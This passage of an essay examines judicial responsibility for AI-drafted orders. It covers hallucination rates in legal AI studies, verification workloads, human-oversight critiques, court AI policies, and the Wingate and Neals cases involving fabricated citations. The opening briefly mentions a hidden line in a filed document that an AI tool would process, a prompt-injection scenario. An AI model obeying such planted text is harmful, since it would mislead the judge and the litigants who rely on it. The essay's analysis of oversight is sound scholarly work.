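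A second AI tool might not help, because it would process the same hidden line. Converting the document to plain text should expose the words, but someone would have to think of doing it. Otherwise the judge depends on having read Reyes's own statement.

### How often the tools are wrong

The best-known error rates for legal research tools are out of date. They come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had connected to their own legal databases. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, and one cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. People still quote these figures against current products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*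 (2026) calls this foolish because the study left out newer models even when it appeared.

Later results are better. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three specialist legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal questions. When the tools gave an answer, it was accurate 78% to 81% of the time. Every tool scored higher overall than practising lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI. The overall score also covered the quality of the sources and the clarity of the answer. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the test gives no rate for the products in the Stanford study.

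Errors from those companies' newer tools still reach the courts. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* reports that another federal court dealt in October with a filer who had used legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool and admitted not checking them. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they are reason enough not to skip the checks just because a tool comes from a legal publisher.

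Liu and colleagues tested general chatbots for a narrower kind of error, citations that do not exist or belong to a different case. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 got about 25% wrong, the best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024) got 1.23% wrong, and GPT-5.1 (late 2025) got 6.57% wrong. Models newer than those tested may do better or worse. The newer models in the test also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. These rates exclude real cases that the model described wrongly.

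### Thirty citations

A small error rate adds up over a long order. If each of 30 citations independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Checks that catch nine in ten errors reduce the chance for each citation to 0.1% and the chance for the whole order to about 3%. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance of at least one false citation is about 87% before these checks and 18% after.

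Errors probably cluster on obscure points, so fewer orders than calculated would contain an error, but some would contain several. The calculations also leave out omissions, because a missing case is not one of the 30 citations.

The time needed is harder to estimate. The figures below are guesses for a moderately difficult order when the person checking the facts has already read the file.

| Check | Assumed work | Time |
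|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 30 citations at 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Quotation is exact | 15 quotations at 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Source supports the proposition | 30 citations at 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Source is still good law | 30 citations at 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| No contrary authority left out | 3 legal issues at 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Facts match the record | 20 statements at 3 minutes | 1 hour |

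On these guesses, the full set of checks takes ten hours, and the three that depend most on software take two of those hours. In Reyes's case, those three checks would have caught the misquotation and the 2019 statute, but not the returned payment or the 2022 decision. A judge told only to "verify" could plausibly claim to have done so after two hours or ten, which is probably the best argument for naming the checks.

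### Who should do the checking?

The Sedona guidelines, which Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* adapts, require a human to always verify AI responses, but the human need not be the judge. A clerk can look up cases and compare quotations as well as a judge can, and may be quicker. Other checks are harder to delegate. Under the English guidance, judges should read the underlying documents themselves, and deciding whether *Marsh* covers Reyes's situation is close to deciding the case.

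California's standard extends to AI material that others prepare for the judge, so a judge there should not assume that the clerk has checked it. Asking which cases the clerk actually read would be a sensible start. The person who prompted the AI may already find its answer convincing, so it also helps if someone else checks it. Judges Wingate and Neals have changed their chambers' procedures since their AI errors.

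Another AI tool might be able to do the checking, since a separate check can catch things that the first request missed. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a model working on tax problems calculated answers despite contradictions that researchers had planted in the facts. When they asked it to check the same facts, it identified the conflict.

AI can also help check whether a source supports the proposition, the slowest item in the table. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not answerable from it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, but the researchers had also used it to build the test, which may have raised its score.

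Across all seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted passed as supported, and so did 15.4% of the claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. Some of those mistakes look harmless, such as accepting a claim that described an offence in plain English where the decision gave only the section number, which many lawyers would also accept. Others would matter in a judgment, such as accepting a claim that the court had relied on a precedent it never cited.

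Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But a simple majority vote would not necessarily help. At least four of the models were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.65%, while Gemini by itself was wrong on about 3%. Having a person read the source whenever the models disagree would be safer, though it takes more time.

AI checkers did worse when they had to find the errors and look up the sources themselves. Liu and colleagues built a test from short legal passages, most of them from real briefs, and inserted false citations into some. Their GPT-5 system found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A system using Claude Opus 4.8 had fewer false alarms, about a quarter of its warnings, but found only 63% of the errors. A clerk could use either system to choose where to look first, but neither is reliable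 enough for the clerk to assume that a draft with no warnings has no errors.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Ten hours may be longer than a good clerk would need to write the order from scratch. Yuvaraj (2025) named this objection in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. He hypothesizes that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings correspondingly more verification work, so the tools will often have negligible value. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that lawyers could face negligence claims over AI-generated mistakes, which gives them another reason to check.

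A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers can save time on parts of a file other than legal research. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to verify, from core legal work, which takes a lot. When Birss uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in a finished judgment, he can verify the results easily because he can see at once whether two paragraphs conflict. An answer about the law on an unfamiliar subject is very hard to verify.

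Much of the ten hours is also work that chambers should be doing anyway. The judge has to know the file, and a clerk's own draft can contain a misquotation or an overruled case. A fair comparison would be between the total time it takes to write and check an AI draft and the total for a clerk's draft. Nobody seems to have measured this for judges. If chambers have been signing clerks' drafts with very little checking, using AI will seem slow by comparison, but some of the extra time goes to checks that the clerks' drafts needed too.

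When checking takes longer than doing the work by hand, it is sensible to do the work by hand. Williams lists the options for a lawyer in that position: turn down the task, not use the tool, use it only on parts the lawyer can check, verify everything despite the time it takes, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk. Judges generally cannot turn down a case because it is difficult to research. They also have less excuse for accepting the remaining risk, because it falls on litigants who had no say in the choice of tool.

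### Keeping a record of the checks

Nobody can later confirm that a citation was checked without a record, whoever did the checking. Williams notes that New York already retains the AI prompts of judges and court staff and can audit or disclose them. Lebovits would also look at draft histories, clerks' emails and document metadata for evidence of how an opinion came about. These records can show that someone used AI on Reyes's case, but not necessarily that anyone read *Marsh*. To show that, chambers would need a short log of each citation, who checked it, in which database, and what they found.

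Williams thinks that policies and documented workflows, though easy to audit, create an "illusion of diligence" when nobody knows how well the reviewers perform. He wants evidence on how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. His proposals include public tests that researchers keep up to date, and software that lets courts and lawyers test a tool on their own confidential documents. Each test result would be labelled with the tool's version, the task and the jurisdiction. In a dispute over a false citation, investigators could then reconstruct the documents, the prompt and the version of the tool that produced it.

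Lawyers already have a similar check for technology-assisted review, in which software picks out relevant documents from a large collection. Courts have accepted this kind of review for over a decade because people can check a sample and estimate how much the software missed. The accuracy of generated text is harder to measure, partly because each document is different and a single invented case can be serious even if the text is accurate on average.

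Chambers could still collect useful evidence with little effort if their logs included the errors they found. A clerk who writes down that the AI misquoted *Marsh* and missed the 2022 decision gives the next clerk some idea of where to look. After a few hundred orders, a court would know which checks most often reveal errors. It would also need to recheck a sample of orders from scratch, since the log would omit errors that everybody missed.

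## The view that responsibility needs limits, disclosure and institutional safeguards

Supporters of a third view would keep the judge responsible, but add limits on what AI may do, disclosure to the parties, and duties on the institutions that buy and supply the tools. Every check on Ms Reyes's order falls to the judge or the clerk, who may not have chosen the AI tool, probably don't know how often it fails, and can't control how many cases arrive each week. Supporters argue that naming the judge as responsible changes none of these conditions.

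### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people come to blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because the nearest person takes the blame and people still think the machine is sound.

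One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor the automation more than they fly. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news outlets focused on the pilots' mistakes.

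US aviation law has a rule much like the courts' responsibility clause. For decades, a federal regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Software took over much of the flying during that time, and Elish objects that responsibility did not shift along with control.

Judges have much more control than those pilots had. They usually have days to decide, they can read the file, and they can often refuse to use the tool. A judge who pastes a chatbot's answer into an order without reading it is careless, and the term "moral crumple zone" does not apply. It fits better if a court administration supplies software that summarises case files, sets workloads on the assumption that judges will use it, and gives them no error rates. That judge would answer for omissions they had little chance of noticing. Elish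 is also concerned with the *nearest* operator, who in chambers may be a clerk or an intern. A clause that names the judge at least makes it harder to leave all the blame with the most junior person involved.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the accidents became widely known. Courts could learn from this case, because if nobody records what an AI tool produced, investigators will have only the judge's conduct to examine.

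### When oversight makes a bad tool acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He compared these policies with research on how people use such tools and concluded that people could not reliably oversee them. People often defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they overrule it, they tend to make the decision worse. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before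 trial, which raised detention rates.

Green next argues that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and about due process, but it let judges consult the scores at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's doubts still apply even when a judge makes the final decision.

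The District of Columbia's courts have a similar combination of rules. Murph reports that their 2025 policy forbids users to delegate decisions to AI and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they produce with it. But a guide for court support staff lists predicting case outcomes and assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending as permissible uses. Green's argument implies that the ban on delegation shouldn't reassure anyone until there is evidence that judges can use such predictions well.

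Most of Green's evidence, however, concerns predictions and alerts, which are harder to check than much of the AI material in chambers. A clerk can look up *Marsh* in a minute but has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's argument is therefore weak against a rule that someone must check citations. It applies more to AI summaries, whose omissions are much harder to find. Green also cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and other people to give more weight to risk, often without realising it. A summary that opens with Reyes's missed payments might likewise lead a judge to give them more weight, even if the judge then reads the whole file. If so, the English instruction to read the underlying documents would help less than it appears to.

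### Ruling out some uses

The simplest limit is a ban, such as the one on using AI to reach findings or judgments in Kerala's district courts. A judge who lets a chatbot decide a point breaks that rule even if the chatbot was right. Adequate checking is therefore no defence, although a judge can argue it under a duty to verify. The responsibility clause still applies alongside the ban, and SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) notes that the judge remains fully responsible for the content and integrity of the order.

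Kerala backs up the ban with two other rules. Judges and staff may use only AI tools approved by the High Court or India's Supreme Court, which excludes ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Bar and Bench. They must also log every use of AI, including which tool they used and how they verified the output, as Storyboard18 reports in *No AI Verdicts* (2025). But because judges and staff keep the log themselves, anyone who breaks the ban has good reason not to record it.

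The usual objection to bans is that some people will ignore them. Judge Neals had banned AI in his chambers, but a member of staff still used it for a faulty order in New Jersey. Indian judges are under more pressure than most, with over 50 million cases pending according to The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?* A judge with a long case list may use a public chatbot on a phone despite a ban, without the security of an approved tool or any record of the use. A strict ban could therefore make the worst uses of AI harder to detect. It would still deter some people, and it would make clear that anyone caught using AI had done something wrong.

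Bans can also go out of date, depending on the reason for them. Williams reports that New York's court system considers general-purpose AI tools, whether on public or private models, unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may produce false citations and analysis. Birss's ChatGPT paragraph would have gone against that policy. Yet in the Vals AI test of July 2025, ChatGPT was about as accurate as three specialist legal products, so the distinction between general and legal tools may not be a good guide to accuracy. Better accuracy would not be a reason to lift Kerala's ban on AI findings if the ban exists because litigants are entitled to a judge's decision.

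### What does approval mean?

In New York, the court system's technology division approves the products that judges and staff may use. Williams points out that approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is good at a particular task. The approval is still useful, because a judge can't easily find out where a company stores confidential documents. But a busy judge may treat the list of approved products as a recommendation and check their output less.

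Nobody in the New York system has the job of filling this gap. The committee behind the policy consists of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve when their regular duties allow. Williams thinks this arrangement suits guidance better than research. He calls the result a "misallocation", in which the people least able to evaluate AI have to do it. At least one judge has improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. Approvals also go out of date because companies keep changing their models, and performance can shift even when the product's name and version number stay the same.

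Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with test evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish the justification and wait for public review and approval. Without the evidence, it could not use the tool, even if it promised human oversight.

Courts could do a version of this with closed cases. Suppose a court tests an AI summariser on 200 old files and finds that ten summaries leave out something important. It gives judges the summaries and the files, and the judges notice six of the omissions. They miss the other four, or 2% of the 200 cases. The court could run the same test on summaries by clerks and compare the results. It would then know whether the tool was an improvement and how much checking it needed, which no individual judge could find out from daily work.

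Testing of this sort seems to be rare. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, commissioned a review that mapped 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in UK administrative, civil and family justice (*Artificial intelligence and justice*). According to the foundation's summary, *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, the review found that deployment is "materially outpacing the production of independent evidence" about its effects on the public.

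Green's public approval stage would be harder to adapt. If a legislature or ministry had to approve the software that judges use, it would gain some influence over how they work, and governments are often parties to their cases. A panel of judges and outside experts could approve the software instead, but this would somewhat reduce the democratic control that Green wants.

New York, Kerala and the District of Columbia also require training. Williams is sceptical because training is cheap, it lets an institution show that it is doing something, and trainers cannot teach error rates that nobody has measured. Green reports that training reduces people's deference to automated advice but does not eliminate it. He is more hopeful about asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which can improve the result. A court could ask judges to read the parties'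 main arguments and note a provisional view before opening the AI summary. This would take very little extra time if they were going to read those arguments anyway.

### Telling the parties

Litigants can't challenge a use of AI that they don't know about. McNall disclosed his use voluntarily. A disclosure rule could require one or two sentences in every judgment naming the tool and the tasks it performed. The losing side would then know where to look for mistakes, but only after the decision, when an appeal may cost more than the case is worth.

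Earlier disclosure would be more useful. A judge who relied on an AI summary could send it to both sides and give them a few days to correct it, much as Bessemer City had a chance to object to the draft findings. Reyes's lawyer would probably notice at once that the summary left out the returned payment. Sharing the summary would reveal little about the judge's deliberations, because it describes the parties' own documents. Early disclosure works less well for people without lawyers, who may not know which omissions matter.

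Critics of disclosure worry that it could lead to satellite disputes, which concern how the judge worked instead of the case itself. A losing party who learned that the judge had used AI might demand the prompts, the drafts and the model's version number. Disputes over litigants' prompts have already begun. Williams cites a New York decision that gives a litigant's own prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material. Voluntary disclosure is also unfair to judges who admit using AI, because they invite appeals that judges who stay silent avoid.

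A narrow rule could prevent most of these disputes by requiring a short standard statement about AI use, giving the parties the AI summary but not the prompts, and limiting appeals to defects in the decision itself. As with copying in *Cojocaru*, a judge's use of AI alone would then not be enough to win an appeal. But if the statement were too standard, judges would write that AI "may have assisted" in every judgment, and readers would learn nothing from it.

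### The English position statement

On 9 October 2026 the English judiciary adopted several of these safeguards in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes the approach as "cautious but positive". Birss issued the statement as lead judge for AI, shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. It is for the senior judges who work on AI adoption with the Judicial Office, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice, whereas the existing guidance is addressed to individual judges and their staff.

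Scottish Legal News's *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have web access switched off. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will consider legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead. It will also give people a way to raise concerns. The Judicial College will continue to offer judges training and guidance.

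Switching off web access protects confidential material, but it also stops the tool from looking up current law. This limitation should make judges even less inclined to use these tools for research, which the guidance already discourages.

The judiciary has also run pilots, starting with lower-risk uses. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, lists summarising, transcription, redaction, building chronologies and analysing documents among the tasks. The pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. This testing is close to what Green and Williams ask for. Other courts could learn from the results if the judiciary published them in full.

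The statement is as strict on personal responsibility as anything before it. It requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work", and says the judge "remains fully accountable". Taken literally, this leaves less room for clerks to do the checking than the duty to verify in the 2025 guidance. The steering group chooses the tool, but the judge answers for everything the tool produces. The group's approval should make bad tools less likely. If the group does approve one, the judge is still the person most likely to take the blame, which is the outcome Elish describes.

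### Duties on administrations and suppliers

Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, thinks the safeguards have fallen behind the technology. Her report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, *Delegated by default?*, appeared about a month after the position statement. Byrom argues that tight budgets, the disappointing results of a £1 billion court reform programme and the rapid arrival of generative AI have led the government and the courts service to rely on privately owned technology without ever adopting this as a policy. In earlier court reforms, public ownership had been a deliberate choice.

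Byrom gives family judges' use of Copilot as an example. She found that these uses had emerged "piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and judicial speeches", according to *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026). Microsoft said that Copilot should not be used in ways that could affect someone's legal status or rights, but almost everything a family judge decides does affect them. If the supplier disclaims such uses, the court provides the tool and the judge takes full responsibility, the two organisations with most control over the software are the least accountable. ExChange Wales's *Delegated By Default?* adds that Byrom recommends improving governance, transparency and consumer protection.

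A court could fix some of these problems through a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing the model, report known faults, keep logs and let independent researchers test the product. A single court may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from Microsoft, but a national courts service might.

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative tools, such as software for anonymising judgments, are excluded. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. Courts that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,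 training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, after the European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start date.

Green's evidence is a reason to expect little from the instruction to stay alert. The duties on suppliers are more promising because they don't depend on how carefully a judge reads. However, their scope is uncertain because the category depends on what a system is *intended* for, so a general chatbot that a judge uses on a case may not be covered.

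One objection to spreading duties this widely is that everyone can blame someone else. Elish calls this the "problem of many hands", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that so many programmers and executives had worked on that it was hard to hold any one of them to account. A judge might similarly point to the approved list, the administration to the supplier's test results, and the supplier to its terms of use. Official approval can even protect a faulty product. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, although people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly.

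The objection is a good one against splitting a single responsibility, but most of these proposals don't require that. The judge can stay fully answerable to the parties for the order, so that Reyes can appeal without having to find out whose software misread her bank statement. The administration would answer separately for choosing a tool without testing it, and the supplier for hiding a known fault. For this to mean much, somebody outside the administration would need the power to investigate its choice and publish the findings. An English steering group chaired by a senior judge is a start, but it can't be expected to investigate itself.

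## Court orders issued with AI errors

Judges Wingate and Neals were responsible for the orders they issued in the summer of 2025, even though the federal courts' interim AI guidance did not come out until about a week after both judges had withdrawn the orders. Both cases are unusually well documented because Senator Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to each judge on 6 October 2025 to ask what part AI had played. Both answered in letters to the Administrative Office, which were then passed on to Grassley.

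### The Mississippi restraining order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which stops public schools and universities from requiring diversity training or running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. It also restricts what they may teach about race, sex and several other subjects. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, and on Sunday 20 July Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, blocking the law until the court could hold a fuller hearing.

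The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, and two defendants whom nobody had sued (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). It attributed to the Act four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations from four people who are not in the record. It stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. Vance and Bose (2025) found in *AI ruling?* that it also misquoted the plaintiffs' complaint.

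Some of these errors, such as a wrong name in the list of parties, were embarrassing but fairly harmless because they have no bearing on whether the law is constitutional. The claim about the three universities is more serious because anyone seeking a restraining order must show that they will suffer irreparable harm without it, and a court might accept a cancelled programme as that kind of harm. The false quotations also matter because the plaintiffs argued that the law was too vague, and a judge can only decide that by reading the legislature's actual words.

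Two days later, the state's lawyers filed a motion pointing out the wrong parties in the order and the allegations that were missing from the complaint (Corder, 2025, *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*). The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. On 23 July a corrected order replaced the first one, which disappeared from the public docket. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that the replacement had a filing stamp of 20 July, although Wingate had signed and dated it 22 July.

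The state then asked Wingate to restore the original order and explain what had happened. Its lawyers expected the case to reach the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and wanted that court to have every document, according to News From The States. Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the errors clerical and relied on Rule 60(a), which lets federal courts correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He also noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order.

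Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer who does this, "but it's not true in the other direction". She thought the public would probably never find out what had happened unless an appeals court insisted. Grassley, who had no power over the case, got an explanation first.

### Wingate's explanation

Wingate (2025) wrote on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but an early draft that had skipped this review was posted in place of the final version. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had taken appropriate action over the clerk's conduct,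 without specifying what.

Wingate also wrote that he had called the mistakes "clerical" because they came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. That is much broader than the usual meaning, which covers errors such as a mistyped date. Under his definition, an invented witness is also a clerical error if the judge would have reached the same decision without her.

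The letter leaves out who put the draft on the docket and whether Wingate had read it first. If he hadn't, the state was bound for several days by an order that was his in name only. If he had, he failed to notice 11 plaintiffs who were not in his case. The first possibility is a bigger problem for the view that a judge need only answer for the result, because that view assumes the judge has at least chosen to adopt the text.

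The letter also omits an error that was still on the docket. Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case presented as a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The name is plausible because Norfolk is in Virginia, which the Fourth Circuit covers. But Vance and Bose reported on 28 July that they couldn't find the case. Nearly three months later, Wingate wrote that it was "my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited", but did not mention *Cousins*.

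His chambers had probably corrected only the errors that the state complained about. This is an easy mistake to make under pressure, and the replacement appeared within a day of the motion. But once a draft is known to contain invented declarations, nothing else in it can be trusted, and looking up *Cousins* would have taken about a minute. The letter to Conrad also twice misstates the docket number as 21-cv-417, although the case dates from 2025 and the first paragraph has the number right.

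### What the appeals court did

In August 2025, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction meant to block parts of the law until the final ruling. He had better evidence by then. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he lists witnesses such as Amy Coronado, a doctoral student and treasurer of a campus group for women in science, and Cliff Johnson, a law professor. The state called no witnesses and did only limited cross-examination.

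The state appealed the injunction. Temporary restraining orders normally can't be appealed, so without the later injunction the Fifth Circuit might never have looked at the July errors.

Ten days before the hearing, the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue about whether another judge should take over. Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether he thought the use of false AI material was "a pretty serious matter". McDuff agreed but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a panel member also asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

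McDuff may well have been right, but nobody outside chambers can check. Wingate did not say in his letter whether he had decided to block the law before the clerk opened Perplexity. He reached the same result in the corrected order and again after hearing witnesses, which is some evidence that the false material made no difference. But judges may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have already announced publicly.

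On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", and that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. The clerk's role did not soften the criticism. The panel removed Wingate for "extraordinarily grave errors", as quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors'*.

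Only two of the three judges endorsed that criticism. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, but Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). She therefore agreed to remove Wingate from the case without adopting her colleagues' reasons.

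It is unclear how much the AI errors contributed to the loss of the injunction. Robinson lists the invented material among the majority's reasons, along with what the majority considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Those misreadings may not have come from AI, and the injunction might have fallen because of them alone. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it gave the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to interpret it.

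The reassignment is easier to trace to the errors. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for removing a judge from a case, and the panel found that Wingate's conduct met both. Under the first, the court weighs whether the judge would struggle to set aside earlier mistaken views, whether a change would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work a new judge would have to repeat. Under the second, the court asks whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Neither test depends directly on how carefully a judge checked a draft. A judge who made an equally bad citation error but admitted it at once and left the original on the docket might have kept the case.

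### A new judge but no penalty

The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier, another panel of the same court had fined a lawyer $2,500 (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors*, 2026). Her use of AI had introduced 21 errors into a reply brief, and when the court ordered her to explain, it found her answers "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable".

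The contrast is a little unfair to the Fifth Circuit. Appeals courts review orders, while complaints about a judge's conduct go through a separate disciplinary process. The lawyer was also in trouble for her answers, not just her errors. But Wingate refused to explain his errors when the state asked, and the state could only wait for an appeal. The ruling on what he had done came fifteen months after the first motion.

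Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written the order or asked for any of the invented material. They lost the injunction and the judge who had ruled for them. Wingate had been due to try the case without a jury, so he would have made the final decision too. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) explains that the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing, or after the court refused one.

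The public also nearly lost the evidence when Wingate removed the original order because people without lawyers might cite it in future cases. Smith wrote that the panel was "grateful" and "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate's worry was sensible, but a notice at the top of the order saying that it had been replaced would have dealt with it. The state had asked for the original to be restored on much the same terms.

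### An intern in New Jersey

The New Jersey case attracted less attention. It began three weeks earlier, on 30 June 2025, when Neals's court issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from judicial opinions, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the same day Wingate withdrew his order.

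Neals (2025) told Conrad that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals's chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, though he had only stated the ban orally. The intern's law school also had a strict policy against using it in internships. As in Mississippi, the draft had not gone through the usual review.

Neals called the experience "unforeseeable", which is odd for a judge who had already banned the tool. The danger was also well known by then. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer's AI-generated brief cited seven cases that did not exist. According to a later Fifth Circuit opinion, the brief named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel that had supposedly decided one of them. Neals may not have foreseen that an early draft could get onto the docket without anyone reviewing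 it.

The CorMedix errors stayed on the record for about three weeks before the defence wrote to the court, whereas Mississippi's lawyers responded to the errors in their case within two days. The kind of error may partly explain the difference. Anybody involved in the Mississippi case could see that the list of parties was wrong, but a reader has to open the cited case to find out that a quotation is fake.

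Neals acknowledged the mistake in a footnote to his final opinion, writing that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and then withdrawn it. This is accurate, and it is more than Wingate had put on his own docket. But the footnote does not mention ChatGPT, and a lawyer reading it would probably assume that someone had uploaded the wrong file. The intern's role became public only because of Grassley's inquiry.

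The two explanations are also less independent than they look. The letters are dated a day apart, and both describe "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process", followed by an identical sentence saying it should never have been docketed. The letters also have nearly the same footnote about AI in the judges' citation-checking software. Perhaps the same thing happened in both chambers, and the judges or their advisers shared the wording. But nobody has published a draft history or docketing log from either court that would confirm this.

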